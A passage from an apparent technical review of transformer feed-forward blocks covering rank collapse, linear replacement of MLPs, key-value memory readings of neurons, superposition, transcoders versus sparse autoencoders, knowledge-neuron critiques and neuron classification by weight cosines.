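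Skip connections, which Dong and colleagues call "crucial", have a much stronger effect because they carry the original token vectors through every layer. In BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors collapsed as soon as the researchers removed the skip connections, and the feed-forward blocks didn't seem to help. The researchers caution that these blocks received inputs unlike those they were trained on, so retraining might have slowed the collapse. In their abstract, they still credit both skip connections and feed-forward blocks with stopping it, which may be why later writers often do the same.

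### What feed-forward blocks are needed for, according to a 2026 reanalysis

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) argues that skip connections prevent rank collapse in real transformers without help from feed-forward blocks. On this account, feed-forward blocks are needed to create nonlinear features.

The part about skip connections is plausible and agrees with Dong and colleagues, but the new theorem adds less than it seems to. According to the theorem, attention with a skip connection increases the rank of almost every matrix that lacks full rank. "Almost every" means all except a set of volume zero, and the matrices that lack full rank form such a set, so the statement as written is true of any map. Rank is also a poor measure of collapse, because a matrix can have full rank even if its rows are almost identical.

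Cirrincione concludes that the GELU function in a feed-forward block adds curvature "unavailable to any composition of attention and residual connections". The argument relies on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that gives the best linear approximation of a function near a point. Cirrincione shows that a stack of attention layers with residual connections has a linear Jacobian.

A linear Jacobian doesn't show that attention cannot create nonlinear features, because the Jacobian of every differentiable function is linear. Near x = 3, the function x² is approximately 9 + 6(x − 3), which is affine, yet x² is curved. By the same argument, a GELU block could not create nonlinear features either. Curvature depends on second derivatives, and softmax has nonzero second derivatives. Huben and Morris construct a counterexample, an attention head with exactly the curvature of a Swish neuron.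 Cirrincione acknowledges that attention is nonlinear overall, and in places makes only the weaker claim that it creates nonlinear features less efficiently.

Attention can produce directions outside the span of the original token vectors (all the vectors that one can build by scaling and adding them), because a head's matrix W_O W_V can turn a vector into any other direction. Cirrincione's proof about skip connections uses an example in which attention does this. This contradicts another statement in the paper's abstract, that no stack of attention layers can produce such directions. The weaker claim about efficiency remains, and Huben and Morris's count of one head per neuron supports it.

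### How much of a trained block a linear map can replace

If conjunctions need a nonlinearity, replacing a feed-forward block with an affine map should make the model worse. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, published in March 2026, tested this in six models. For each layer, it recorded the block's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and used ridge regression (least squares with a small penalty on large weights) to fit the affine map that best predicted the outputs. It then replaced the block with this map, left the rest of the model unchanged and measured perplexity on other text. The table shows the replacements that gave the lowest and highest perplexity in each model, with layers counted from 0.

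| Model | Layers tested | Smallest increase in perplexity | Largest increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% (layer 8) | 12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% (layer 5) | 3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% (layer 5) | 118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% (layer 12) | 29% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% (layer 6) | 32% (layer 2) |
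| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% (layer 10) | 513% (layer 0) |

Replacing a middle layer usually does the least harm. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 makes the model less than 4% worse, while replacing the first layer ruins it. The paper suggests that Pythia needs more nonlinearity than GPT-2 because it runs attention and the feed-forward block in parallel rather than in sequence. The two model families also differ in position encoding and training data, so the cause remains uncertain.

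In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) measured linearity as the share of variance in a block's output that the best affine map explains (R²). In GPT-2 Small, this share was 0.996 in block 2 but only 0.22 in block 8. Pythia-160M has the same size and activation function but a very different block-by-block profile, so linearity depends on what a model has learned as well as on its design. The profiles hardly changed when Whipp replaced Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles.

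An affine map can fit an MLP's output with a high R² and still be a poor replacement for it. In the first block of llama-160m, the affine map explained 96% of the variance, yet substituting it for the MLP raised perplexity by 76 points, from a baseline of about 41. R² gives most weight to the output directions that vary most, which may not be the ones later layers use. In GPT-2's block 2, the R² of 0.996 comes almost entirely from one output direction with enormous variance. For the median output coordinate, R² was 0.16.

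Replacing an MLP block with an affine map can raise perplexity only modestly even when the map fits the block poorly. In two blocks of TinyLlama-1.1B, which has gated blocks, the affine map explained only 4–7% of the variance, but replacing either block raised perplexity by just 3 to 5 points from a baseline of 20. A small increase in perplexity can therefore mean that the block is nearly linear or that the model doesn't depend much on it.

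*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) reports a linearity score of 0.99 for the relationship between the residual stream before and after a layer. Most of the stream passes through a layer unchanged, which makes any layer look linear by this measure. The score fell when the researchers measured only what the layer adds.

#### Layers where a linear map seems to help

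*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* also trained a small classifier, or gate, to choose between the block and its affine substitute at each position. In GPT-2 models, the gate could send 25–56% of positions to the substitute while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Perplexity fell in 4 of the 23 layers tested in GPT-2 Medium and 11 of the 36 in GPT-2 Large, by at most 0.10% and 0.25% respectively. The paper reports the best of several gates for each layer, so improvements this small could be due to chance.

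In a further experiment, the paper replaced the feed-forward blocks in layers 10–13 of GPT-2 Medium with affine maps and trained the rest of the model on more Wikipedia text. Perplexity on Wikipedia fell by 10.2% compared with the original model, and by 13.5% with longer training. A control model with the same extra training and all its blocks intact improved by 14.8%, slightly more than the model with affine maps. This does not support the paper's conclusion that the nonlinear blocks in these layers were "actively harmful". Only a version with trained gates, which mixed each block's output with that of its affine substitute, beat the control. It improved by 17.3%, with the nonlinear blocks still making up about a third of the mixture. This suggests that GPT-2 Medium has more nonlinearity than it needs in these layers, but not that it would be better off with none.

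### Which tokens need the nonlinearity

A linear substitute for the MLP increases prediction error mainly on a small share of tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the increase was 0.003 at the median and 0.45 at the 95th percentile. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) found a similar contrast in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, where seven neurons are active on most tokens. Removing the whole block raised perplexity by 10.1% when all seven were active and by 43.3% when none were.

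Whether a word needs the nonlinearity seems to vary from text to text. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* listed 221 tokens for which the substitute in layer 12 had noticeably increased prediction error on average, and looked for them in other texts. In other Wikipedia articles, 149 of them occurred often enough to test. The substitute still noticeably increased the error for only 47, and for 40 it gave better predictions than the block. The correlation between a token's change in error in the original articles and in the new ones was 0.04, and in fiction it was −0.06. These correlations probably understate the stability somewhat, because some tokens will have made the list through a few unlucky occurrences, and a list restricted to tokens with large increases leaves little variation to correlate. But 13 properties of tokens and their positions, including word frequency and part of speech,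 also explained at most 1.3% of the variation in the change in error.

Context predicts when the nonlinearity matters better than the token itself does, though not well. The paper split each block's input into the token's own vector and everything that attention and earlier blocks had added, and trained a separate gate on each part. In the last layer, the gate given only the context had an AUROC of 0.605, almost the same as the 0.609 of a gate given the full input. The gate given only the token's vector scored 0.567, where chance is 0.5. In the earlier layers tested, the token and context gates differed by at most 0.007, and a gate given only the token's general type always did as well as the context gate. The evidence against using fixed lists of tokens to predict when the nonlinearity matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for using context.

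The conjunction neuron shows why context should matter. At the token "Bridge", a is always 1, so the activation reduces to ReLU(b). The token brings the neuron to its threshold, and the information attention adds determines whether the neuron crosses it. A neuron that stays on one side of its threshold behaves linearly, but for the same token, a neuron can be on either side in different sentences.

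### Why conjunctions can look nearly linear

The proof requires the affine map to be right in all four cases, while the map fitted in the measurements only has to be right on average over the cases that occur in real text. If "Golden Gate" never reached the stream without "Bridge", the third row of the table would never occur, and the affine function f(a, b) = b would match the neuron perfectly. A block may therefore compute a true conjunction and still look linear because its inputs are correlated.

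Rare features have a different effect. Suppose a and b are independent and each is present on 10% of tokens. The best affine map is then 0.1a + 0.1b − 0.01. On the 99% of tokens that lack at least one feature, its error is at most 0.09. On the 1% that have both, where the neuron matters, it gives 0.19 instead of 1. Average error stays low, as it does in GPT-2 Medium, but a few tokens account for most of the squared error. Flex-MemoryLLM's linear part may benefit from the same effect.

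Researchers have looked for simple products in what the affine map leaves unexplained, with mixed results. Whipp added 16 products of pairs of linear readings to the map, which typically raised R² by less than 0.01. Balogh fitted polynomials of up to degree 7 to the unexplained part, which explained at most 6% of its variance in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small and 26% in layer 11. Neither test rules out a large number of separate conjunctions, because Whipp added only 16 products for a block with 3,072 neurons and Balogh's polynomials used only the 50 input directions with the most variance.

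The directions with the most variance can miss much of what the model uses. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the top eight such directions in the middle of GPT-2's residual stream. They held about 95% of the variance, but perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) approximated MLPs with polynomials that included products of all pairs of inputs. These approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of the networks they tested.

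A model made of near-linear blocks is also not itself near-linear. Each linear substitute slightly changes the inputs of later blocks, whose own substitutes were fitted to the original inputs. When Salfati replaced five whole layers, including attention, one after another, perplexity rose by 151 points. Replacing 12 feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Medium at once raised its perplexity by 246%, and further training reduced the increase only to 72%.

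Most of these measurements come from small models several years old. In Mistral 7B, a larger model with gated blocks, Salfati found that a linear map explained 17% of what the first layer adds to the residual stream, 58% for layer 15 and 93% for the last layer. Replacing the whole last layer with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.7 points, while skipping only its feed-forward block raised it by 3.1, so the linear map preserved much of what that block contributes.

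## How neurons match patterns and write output vectors

When Geva and colleagues compare the feed-forward block to a memory, with input weights as keys and output vectors as the content stored under them, they build on an earlier design by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, the neural memory. It computes

MN(x) = Σ p_k o_k, with p = softmax(w_1 · x, w_2 · x, …)

A feed-forward block has the same form, with σ in place of the softmax. Softmax weights must sum to one, so raising one entry's weight lowers the others. In a feed-forward block, each neuron's activation depends only on its own pre-activation, so many neurons, or none, can be strongly active at once.

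The formula describes any network with a single hidden layer, so we learn little about language models from it alone. The comparison is informative only if the input weights match recognisable patterns in text and the output vectors contain something that belongs with those patterns.

### Which texts activate a neuron

Geva and colleagues tested this in their 16-layer model, which was trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 10 neurons per layer at random, 160 in all, and computed their activations at every position of every sentence in the training text. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most and looked for patterns found in at least three of them. The students called a pattern "shallow" if it was a recurring word or phrase and "semantic" if it was a recurring topic.

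They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the sentence beginnings fitted a pattern.

| Layer | Pattern | Text that activates the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ends with "substitutes" | "In German service, they were used as substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, ends with "base" or "bases" | "Aircraft from all four carriers attacked the Australian base" |
| 13 | Ends inside a time range | "Weekend tolls are in effect from 7:00 pm Friday until" |
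| 16 | Television shows | "Time shifting viewing added 57 percent to the episode's" |

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. A test on 1,600 neurons supported this, since removing the last token of a text changed the activation less in the upper layers. The study had no control in which random directions replaced the input weights, so we don't know how many patterns the students would have found for an arbitrary direction.

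The researchers then checked whether the output vectors correspond to these patterns. They multiplied each output vector by the matrix that turns the final stream into predictions, to score every word in the vocabulary. If the block works like a memory of what comes next, the top-scoring word should be the one that follows the texts that activate the neuron. For each neuron, they compared the top-scoring word with the actual next word in the text that activated it most.

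In layers 1 to 10, the top word for a neuron's output vector almost never matched the word that came next in the text that activated the neuron most. From layer 11 the agreement rose, reaching 3.5%. A random word from the vocabulary would match in 0.0004% of cases, but that is a weak baseline, since always guessing "the" would do far better. Some individual neurons show much stronger agreement. The top word for one neuron in layer 15 is "part", which came next in 92% of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most, such as one ending in "owing in large".

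### Output vectors as lists of words

In a follow-up, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at whole lists of high-scoring words instead of only the top one. Let e_w be the row of the prediction matrix for word w, and suppose a neuron with activation m adds m o to the stream. If nothing else changes, the score of w rises by m (e_w · o), which multiplies its probability, before renormalisation, by

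exp(m (e_w · o))

With e_w · o = 0.35 and m = 2, the factor is e^0.7, or about 2. The model's weights fix the dot products, so a neuron with positive activation always favours the same words in the same order, and the text determines only how strongly. The formula covers only the neuron's direct effect on the prediction, not what later layers do with its output.

Graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring words for each of 160 output vectors from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, this time with random vectors as a control. The table shows the share of these words that belonged to a recognisable group. The figures for neurons and whole blocks leave out groups of function words and punctuation.

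| Vector | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector of one neuron | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of the whole block | 19.7% | 11.8% |

One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi", and another promotes relative pronouns such as "which" and "whose". The random vectors did worse than the table suggests, because few of their word groups were based on meaning. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the words from real output vectors belonged to a semantic group, compared with 4% of those from random vectors.

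On this account, a prediction builds up through many additions that each make some words more likely. Researchers can track this by applying the prediction matrix to the stream after each layer. In the Wikipedia model, the top word after the first few layers already matched the final prediction for about a third of texts, and this share grew quickly from layer 10.

The 2022 study measured the ten largest neuron contributions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 to see how a word becomes or stops being the top-scoring one. When a word reached the top position and kept it, these neurons raised its score by 1.3 on average, and the strongest raised it by 8.5. When a word lost the top position, their average effect on its score was close to zero (0.1). Words therefore seem to lose the top position mostly because neurons promote other words. In the last few layers, however, some neurons strongly lower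 the top word's score.

The word lists also partly predict how changing a neuron's activation affects the output. The researchers chose ten GPT-2 neurons whose lists contained words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts selected to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead automatically selected ten neurons whose words a toxicity classifier rated as harmless, the share fell only to 52.7%.

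### Where the account breaks down

Neurons respond to an average of 3.6 patterns each, so many don't act like a single memory entry, which would respond to one kind of text. A neuron in layer 5 of the Wikipedia model responds to sentences that end with "press", whether the word refers to pressing a button or to the news media, and also to a sentence about news that doesn't contain the word. Other neurons respond to unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

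An MLP block also differs from a memory lookup that returns one or a few entries, because it combines the outputs of many neurons. In the Wikipedia model, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000, are active on a typical token. When Geva and colleagues applied the prediction matrix to each block's full output, the top word differed from the top word of every individual neuron in the block in at least 68% of cases. When the block's top word did match a neuron's, it was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". The combined output is also harder to interpret than the individual neurons' outputs, as the last row of the table above shows.

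In early layers, reading output vectors as words works poorly. The students found themes in the word lists at every depth, but in layers 1 to 10 the top word hardly ever matched the next word in the text. Geva and colleagues suggest that lower layers may represent information in a different space from the one the prediction matrix uses. An early neuron can also be useful without favouring any next word, if its output vector activates neurons in later layers.

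### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which features overlap because they outnumber the dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add the condition that a decoder must still be able to recover each feature to a given accuracy.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). The three vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. A mixture is the sum of the colour vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its colour. Reading a colour back means taking the dot product of the mixture with that colour's vector and applying ReLU.

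| Strengths (red, green, blue) | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single colour is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the interference from the overlap. Two equally strong colours are each recovered at half strength. If one of the two is much weaker, it disappears, and if all three colours are present, none is recovered. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning few are present at the same time.

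With five evenly spaced unit vectors in two dimensions, neighbours have a positive dot product of 0.31, which ReLU alone doesn't remove. Adding a bias of −0.31 before the ReLU removes this overlap but also reduces the true feature from 1 to 0.69. A feed-forward neuron performs the same calculation on the residual stream, taking a dot product, adding a bias and applying a ReLU.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

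High-dimensional spaces have room for many more directions with little overlap. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). This lower bound is 0.5 for the three colours, but only about 0.015 for 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Whether the readout is correct also depends on how many features are present at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spread directions, the readout correctly identifies random combinations of up to about d/log n features with high probability. Their guarantee for every possible combination covers only up to about √d features.

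If the two coordinates in the colour example were neurons, the first would respond to red, green and blue. We would therefore expect superposition to produce polysemantic neurons, but they don't prove it. As Shi and colleagues point out, rotating features away from the neuron axes is enough to produce them. For example, two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and don't interfere, yet each neuron responds to both.

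### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are spread over many neurons, one can try to recover them by training a second network with more units, few of which are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this for whole feed-forward blocks. A transcoder takes the block's input x̂ and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x̂ + b_enc)

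TC(x̂) = W_dec z + b_dec

Each hidden unit, called a feature, has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which correspond to a neuron's input weights and output vector. Training minimises

‖FFN(x̂) − TC(x̂)‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term penalises differences from the real block's output. The second penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

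A sparse autoencoder has the same architecture but learns to reconstruct its own input, which is a vector from the model, such as the block's output. It can therefore show which features an output contains, but not how the block computed them. Each feature may combine the output vectors of many neurons, and tracing it back to the block's input means accounting for each neuron's nonlinearity.

With transcoders, feature i directly contributes z_i (d_i · e_j) to the input of feature j in a later layer, where z_i is the activation of i, d_i is its decoder vector and e_j is the encoder vector of j. Only z_i depends on the text. One can also take the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token's starting vector. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it seems to detect Polish and similar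 surnames.

Dunefsky and colleagues also compared how interpretable transcoder and autoencoder features are. They examined 50 random features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which method had produced each feature, and judged 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features interpretable. The comparison did not include the block's own neurons.

### Native neurons compared with learned features

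Ye, Suzuki and colleagues made that comparison in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2025), using SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. They tested native neurons both with all activations and with only the ten most active neurons kept on each token. The table gives the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Untrained model |
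|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automatic description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Removal of a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Absorption measures whether a simple concept, such as words that start with "S", is split over several features. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a property from a few features. For automatic description, a language model summarises what activates a feature, then uses the summary to predict the feature's activity on new text. The last test checks whether a property, such as gender, can be removed without affecting a correlated one, such as profession.

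Native neurons do almost as well as an autoencoder's learned features on probing, and also on description if only the ten most active neurons are kept. In layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, description scores were 0.807 for the ten most active neurons and 0.817 for the autoencoder. The learned features have a clear advantage only in separating correlated properties, and Ye and colleagues found that test unstable.

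The last column weakens the conclusion, however, because an untrained model scored 0.798 on sparse probing, higher than the ten most active neurons of the trained one. This test is therefore a poor measure of what a model has learned. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with autoencoders, where those whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The neurons that are easiest to describe also leave out most of the block's output, since the top ten explain only 16% of its variance.

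One of the researchers also judged 50 features from each method without knowing their source. They saw a clear pattern in 14 neurons, 18 neurons from the top-ten version, 15 autoencoder features and 27 transcoder features. Most of the patterns in the transcoder features were superficial, such as a particular word. These counts are far below the 41 out of 50 that Dunefsky and colleagues reported, and below the result of Geva and colleagues, who found a pattern in every neuron. The studies used different criteria, so the counts can only be meaningfully compared within a study.

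#### Neurons in circuits

A stricter test is whether a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like". They reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly by keeping the real activations of about 200 selected neurons and replacing every other neuron's activation with its average. Using a sparse autoencoder required a similar number of units.

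Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the coordinates of the block's output instead of its hidden activations. Circuits built from output coordinates were about 100 times larger. This fits the argument that σ gives individual neurons a special status that residual stream coordinates lack.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and looked for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of one neuron. These features accounted for more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of most models, but there were few of them in early layers.

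They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For most sizes, more than half of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. The others may partly be products of the training method, although some clearly detect something. Of 1,500 two-word phrases, 75.6% had a transcoder feature that activated most strongly on that phrase, while almost none had such a neuron.

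Ye and colleagues had seen much less overlap. Only 3.2% of transcoder features closely matched a neuron's output vector, and 66% matched none. The two results are compatible because the copies that Shabalin and Piotrowski found are a minority of features that are active much more often than the rest, while Ye and colleagues counted every feature equally. Ye and colleagues also used a stricter threshold and looked at a middle layer.

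Shabalin and Piotrowski's results also help in interpreting the low figure for explained variance. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct the block's output. This method preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, even though it reproduced the block's output less accurately.

Neurons are still not monosemantic. At their highest activations, they were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were clearly harder to interpret over their whole range. A gated neuron's activation can also be either strongly positive or strongly negative. These two cases correspond to nearly perpendicular input directions and have opposite effects on the residual stream, so Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two features.

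Most of this evidence comes from dense models, in which every token passes through the same neurons. Early signs suggest that it extends to mixture-of-experts models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tigges and colleagues that found sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

### Is the block a memory?

Dai and colleagues extended the memory account in 2022, arguing that a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" depends on two to five "knowledge neurons". They found these neurons with a gradient-based score, and setting their activations to zero made the correct answer less likely.

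Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, object that the same method finds neurons for grammar just as easily. In BERT, it found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely, but also "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but usually comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed the model's choice between the right and the wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases.

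Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes a fact by rewriting feed-forward weights. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store "token expression patterns", not knowledge.

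These failures are a stronger reason to avoid the word "knowledge" than the word "memory". A phone book lists numbers under names, and changing an entry doesn't help anyone who searches by number or nickname. A memory whose keys match particular wordings should fail in the same way. The evidence is stronger against the idea that each fact is stored in its own few neurons.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, reach a similar view from within the knowledge-neuron approach. They looked for the neurons behind different phrasings of the same question. In LLaMA3-8B, 77% of facts had no stable set of neurons according to all three search methods. For these facts, erasing the neurons found for one phrasing almost never affected the others. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings worked better but more than doubled perplexity. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are associated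 with a query rather than a fact, and that attention helps select which neurons contribute to the answer.

Others still defend the memory account. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the evidence that feed-forward blocks are a place where transformers store facts strong. Some of that evidence comes from the localisation and editing studies that Niu and colleagues dispute, but some doesn't depend on them. In experiments that treat facts as pairs of keys and answers, the number of facts a trained model can store grows with its size at the best rate that theory allows. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows how to build blocks that store such pairs and work inside a transformer. These results support the claim that feed-forward blocks can store facts efficiently, and they are compatible with each fact being spread over many neurons.

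## How an additive update strengthens, weakens or erases what is already there

A feed-forward block can only add to the residual stream, so it can remove a component only by adding its opposite. Suppose the stream x has a component of 2 along the unit vector u, so that x · u = 2. A ReLU neuron with input weights u and output vector −u has a pre-activation of 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The neuron therefore adds −2u, which reduces the component along u to 0 and doesn't change anything perpendicular to u.

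This ignores normalisation. The neuron actually reads the stream divided by Z, the standard deviation of its entries, so its activation is 2/Z. If its output vector is cu, the component becomes

2 + (2/Z) c = 2 (1 + λ), where λ = c/Z

A positive λ strengthens the component, a λ between 0 and −1 weakens it, a λ of −1 erases it, and a λ below −1 reverses its sign. Training fixes c, but Z varies from token to token, so a single neuron exactly erases a component at only one value of Z. A ReLU neuron does nothing if the component is −2, because its pre-activation is then negative. Erasing components of either sign requires a second neuron, with input weights −u and output vector u.

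A gated neuron can erase a component of either sign. Suppose Z is 1, the neuron's input vector is u, its output vector is −u, and its gate reads an unrelated direction. When the gate reading is about 1.28, Swish returns 1, so the neuron adds −2u if the component along u is 2 and +2u if it is −2, cancelling it in both cases. When the gate reading is near zero, the neuron leaves the component almost unchanged.

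### Classes of neuron by input-output angle

Gerstner and Schütze classified every feed-forward neuron in 12 gated models by the cosines between the directions it reads and the direction it writes. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors after both are scaled to length 1. In an ungated neuron, a cosine near 1 between the input weights and the output vector means the neuron strengthens what it reads. A cosine near −1 means it weakens what it reads, and a cosine near 0 means it writes something new.

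A gated neuron has two such cosines, one for its input vector w_k and one for its gate vector g_k. Only the size of the gate's cosine matters, because reversing the signs of w_k and o_k flips the sign of this cosine without changing what the neuron does. A threshold of ±0.5 for a clear relationship gives six classes. The last column shows how the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B divide among them.

| Class | Input and output vectors | Gate and output vectors | Effect when the gate reading is positive | Share of neurons |
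|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Same line | Strengthens a direction that both readings detect | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Near perpendicular | Strengthens one direction if the gate detects another | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Opposed | Same line | Weakens a direction that both readings detect | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Opposed | Near perpendicular | Weakens one direction if the gate detects another | 3.5% |
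| Proportional change | Near perpendicular | Same line | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the other reading | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near perpendicular | Near perpendicular | Writes a direction that it doesn't read | 54.6% |

Cosines beyond 0.5 would almost never arise by chance, since two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. But the cosines are rarely close to 1, so most neurons that strengthen a direction also add something related to it. A neuron might read "Ireland" and write "Dublin", which is why Gerstner and Schütze call this enrichment.

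The distinction between conditional and unconditional classes is not sharp, because a neuron's two readings can be nearly perpendicular and still detect the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Using two such readings makes the neuron more selective than using one. In one conditional enrichment neuron in OLMo-7B, both readings detect "well" as the next word, and the neuron is most active after "Oh".

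Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models, which include versions of Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, but the share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11 of 28. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. The median cosine between input and output vectors falls below zero towards the end of every model, and depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers. Some models also have many conditional depletion neurons in between, up to 17% of a layer in OLMo-1B.

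Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the early neurons add attributes of whatever the text mentions, and that the late ones remove attributes that don't help to predict the next token. They did not test either idea by ablation. This order may be specific to gated models, because Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with opposed input and output weights mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, which is not gated.

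### When a neuron's class and its effect differ

The weights alone don't show how often a neuron is active, or with which sign. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) recorded both for every neuron in OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens of text. Neurons whose output vectors more closely resembled their input vectors tended to have positive gate readings less often. The two enrichment classes in the table above outnumber the two depletion classes by nine to one, but because of this correlation, the ratio overstates the difference in activity.

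A neuron's effect can differ greatly from its class, as one neuron in the last layer shows. Its output vector points towards the word "again", while its gate and input vectors both point away from it, so its weights class it as a depletion neuron. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate reading is positive and the input reading is negative, and the neuron subtracts "again". Where this happens most strongly, the next word is usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead".

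On another 17.3% of tokens, both readings are negative. Swish turns a slightly negative gate reading into a slightly negative number, so the product is positive and the neuron adds "again". The strongest cases occur when "again" is a plausible next word, as after "once". The neuron then strengthens a prediction that we would expect it to weaken, based on its weights.

Small negative values matter in other neurons too. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) identified a small group of neurons whose negative pre-activations help models handle grammar. Ablating other neurons did more damage on tests unrelated to grammar, although the effect on perplexity was the same.

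### What whole layers do to the stream

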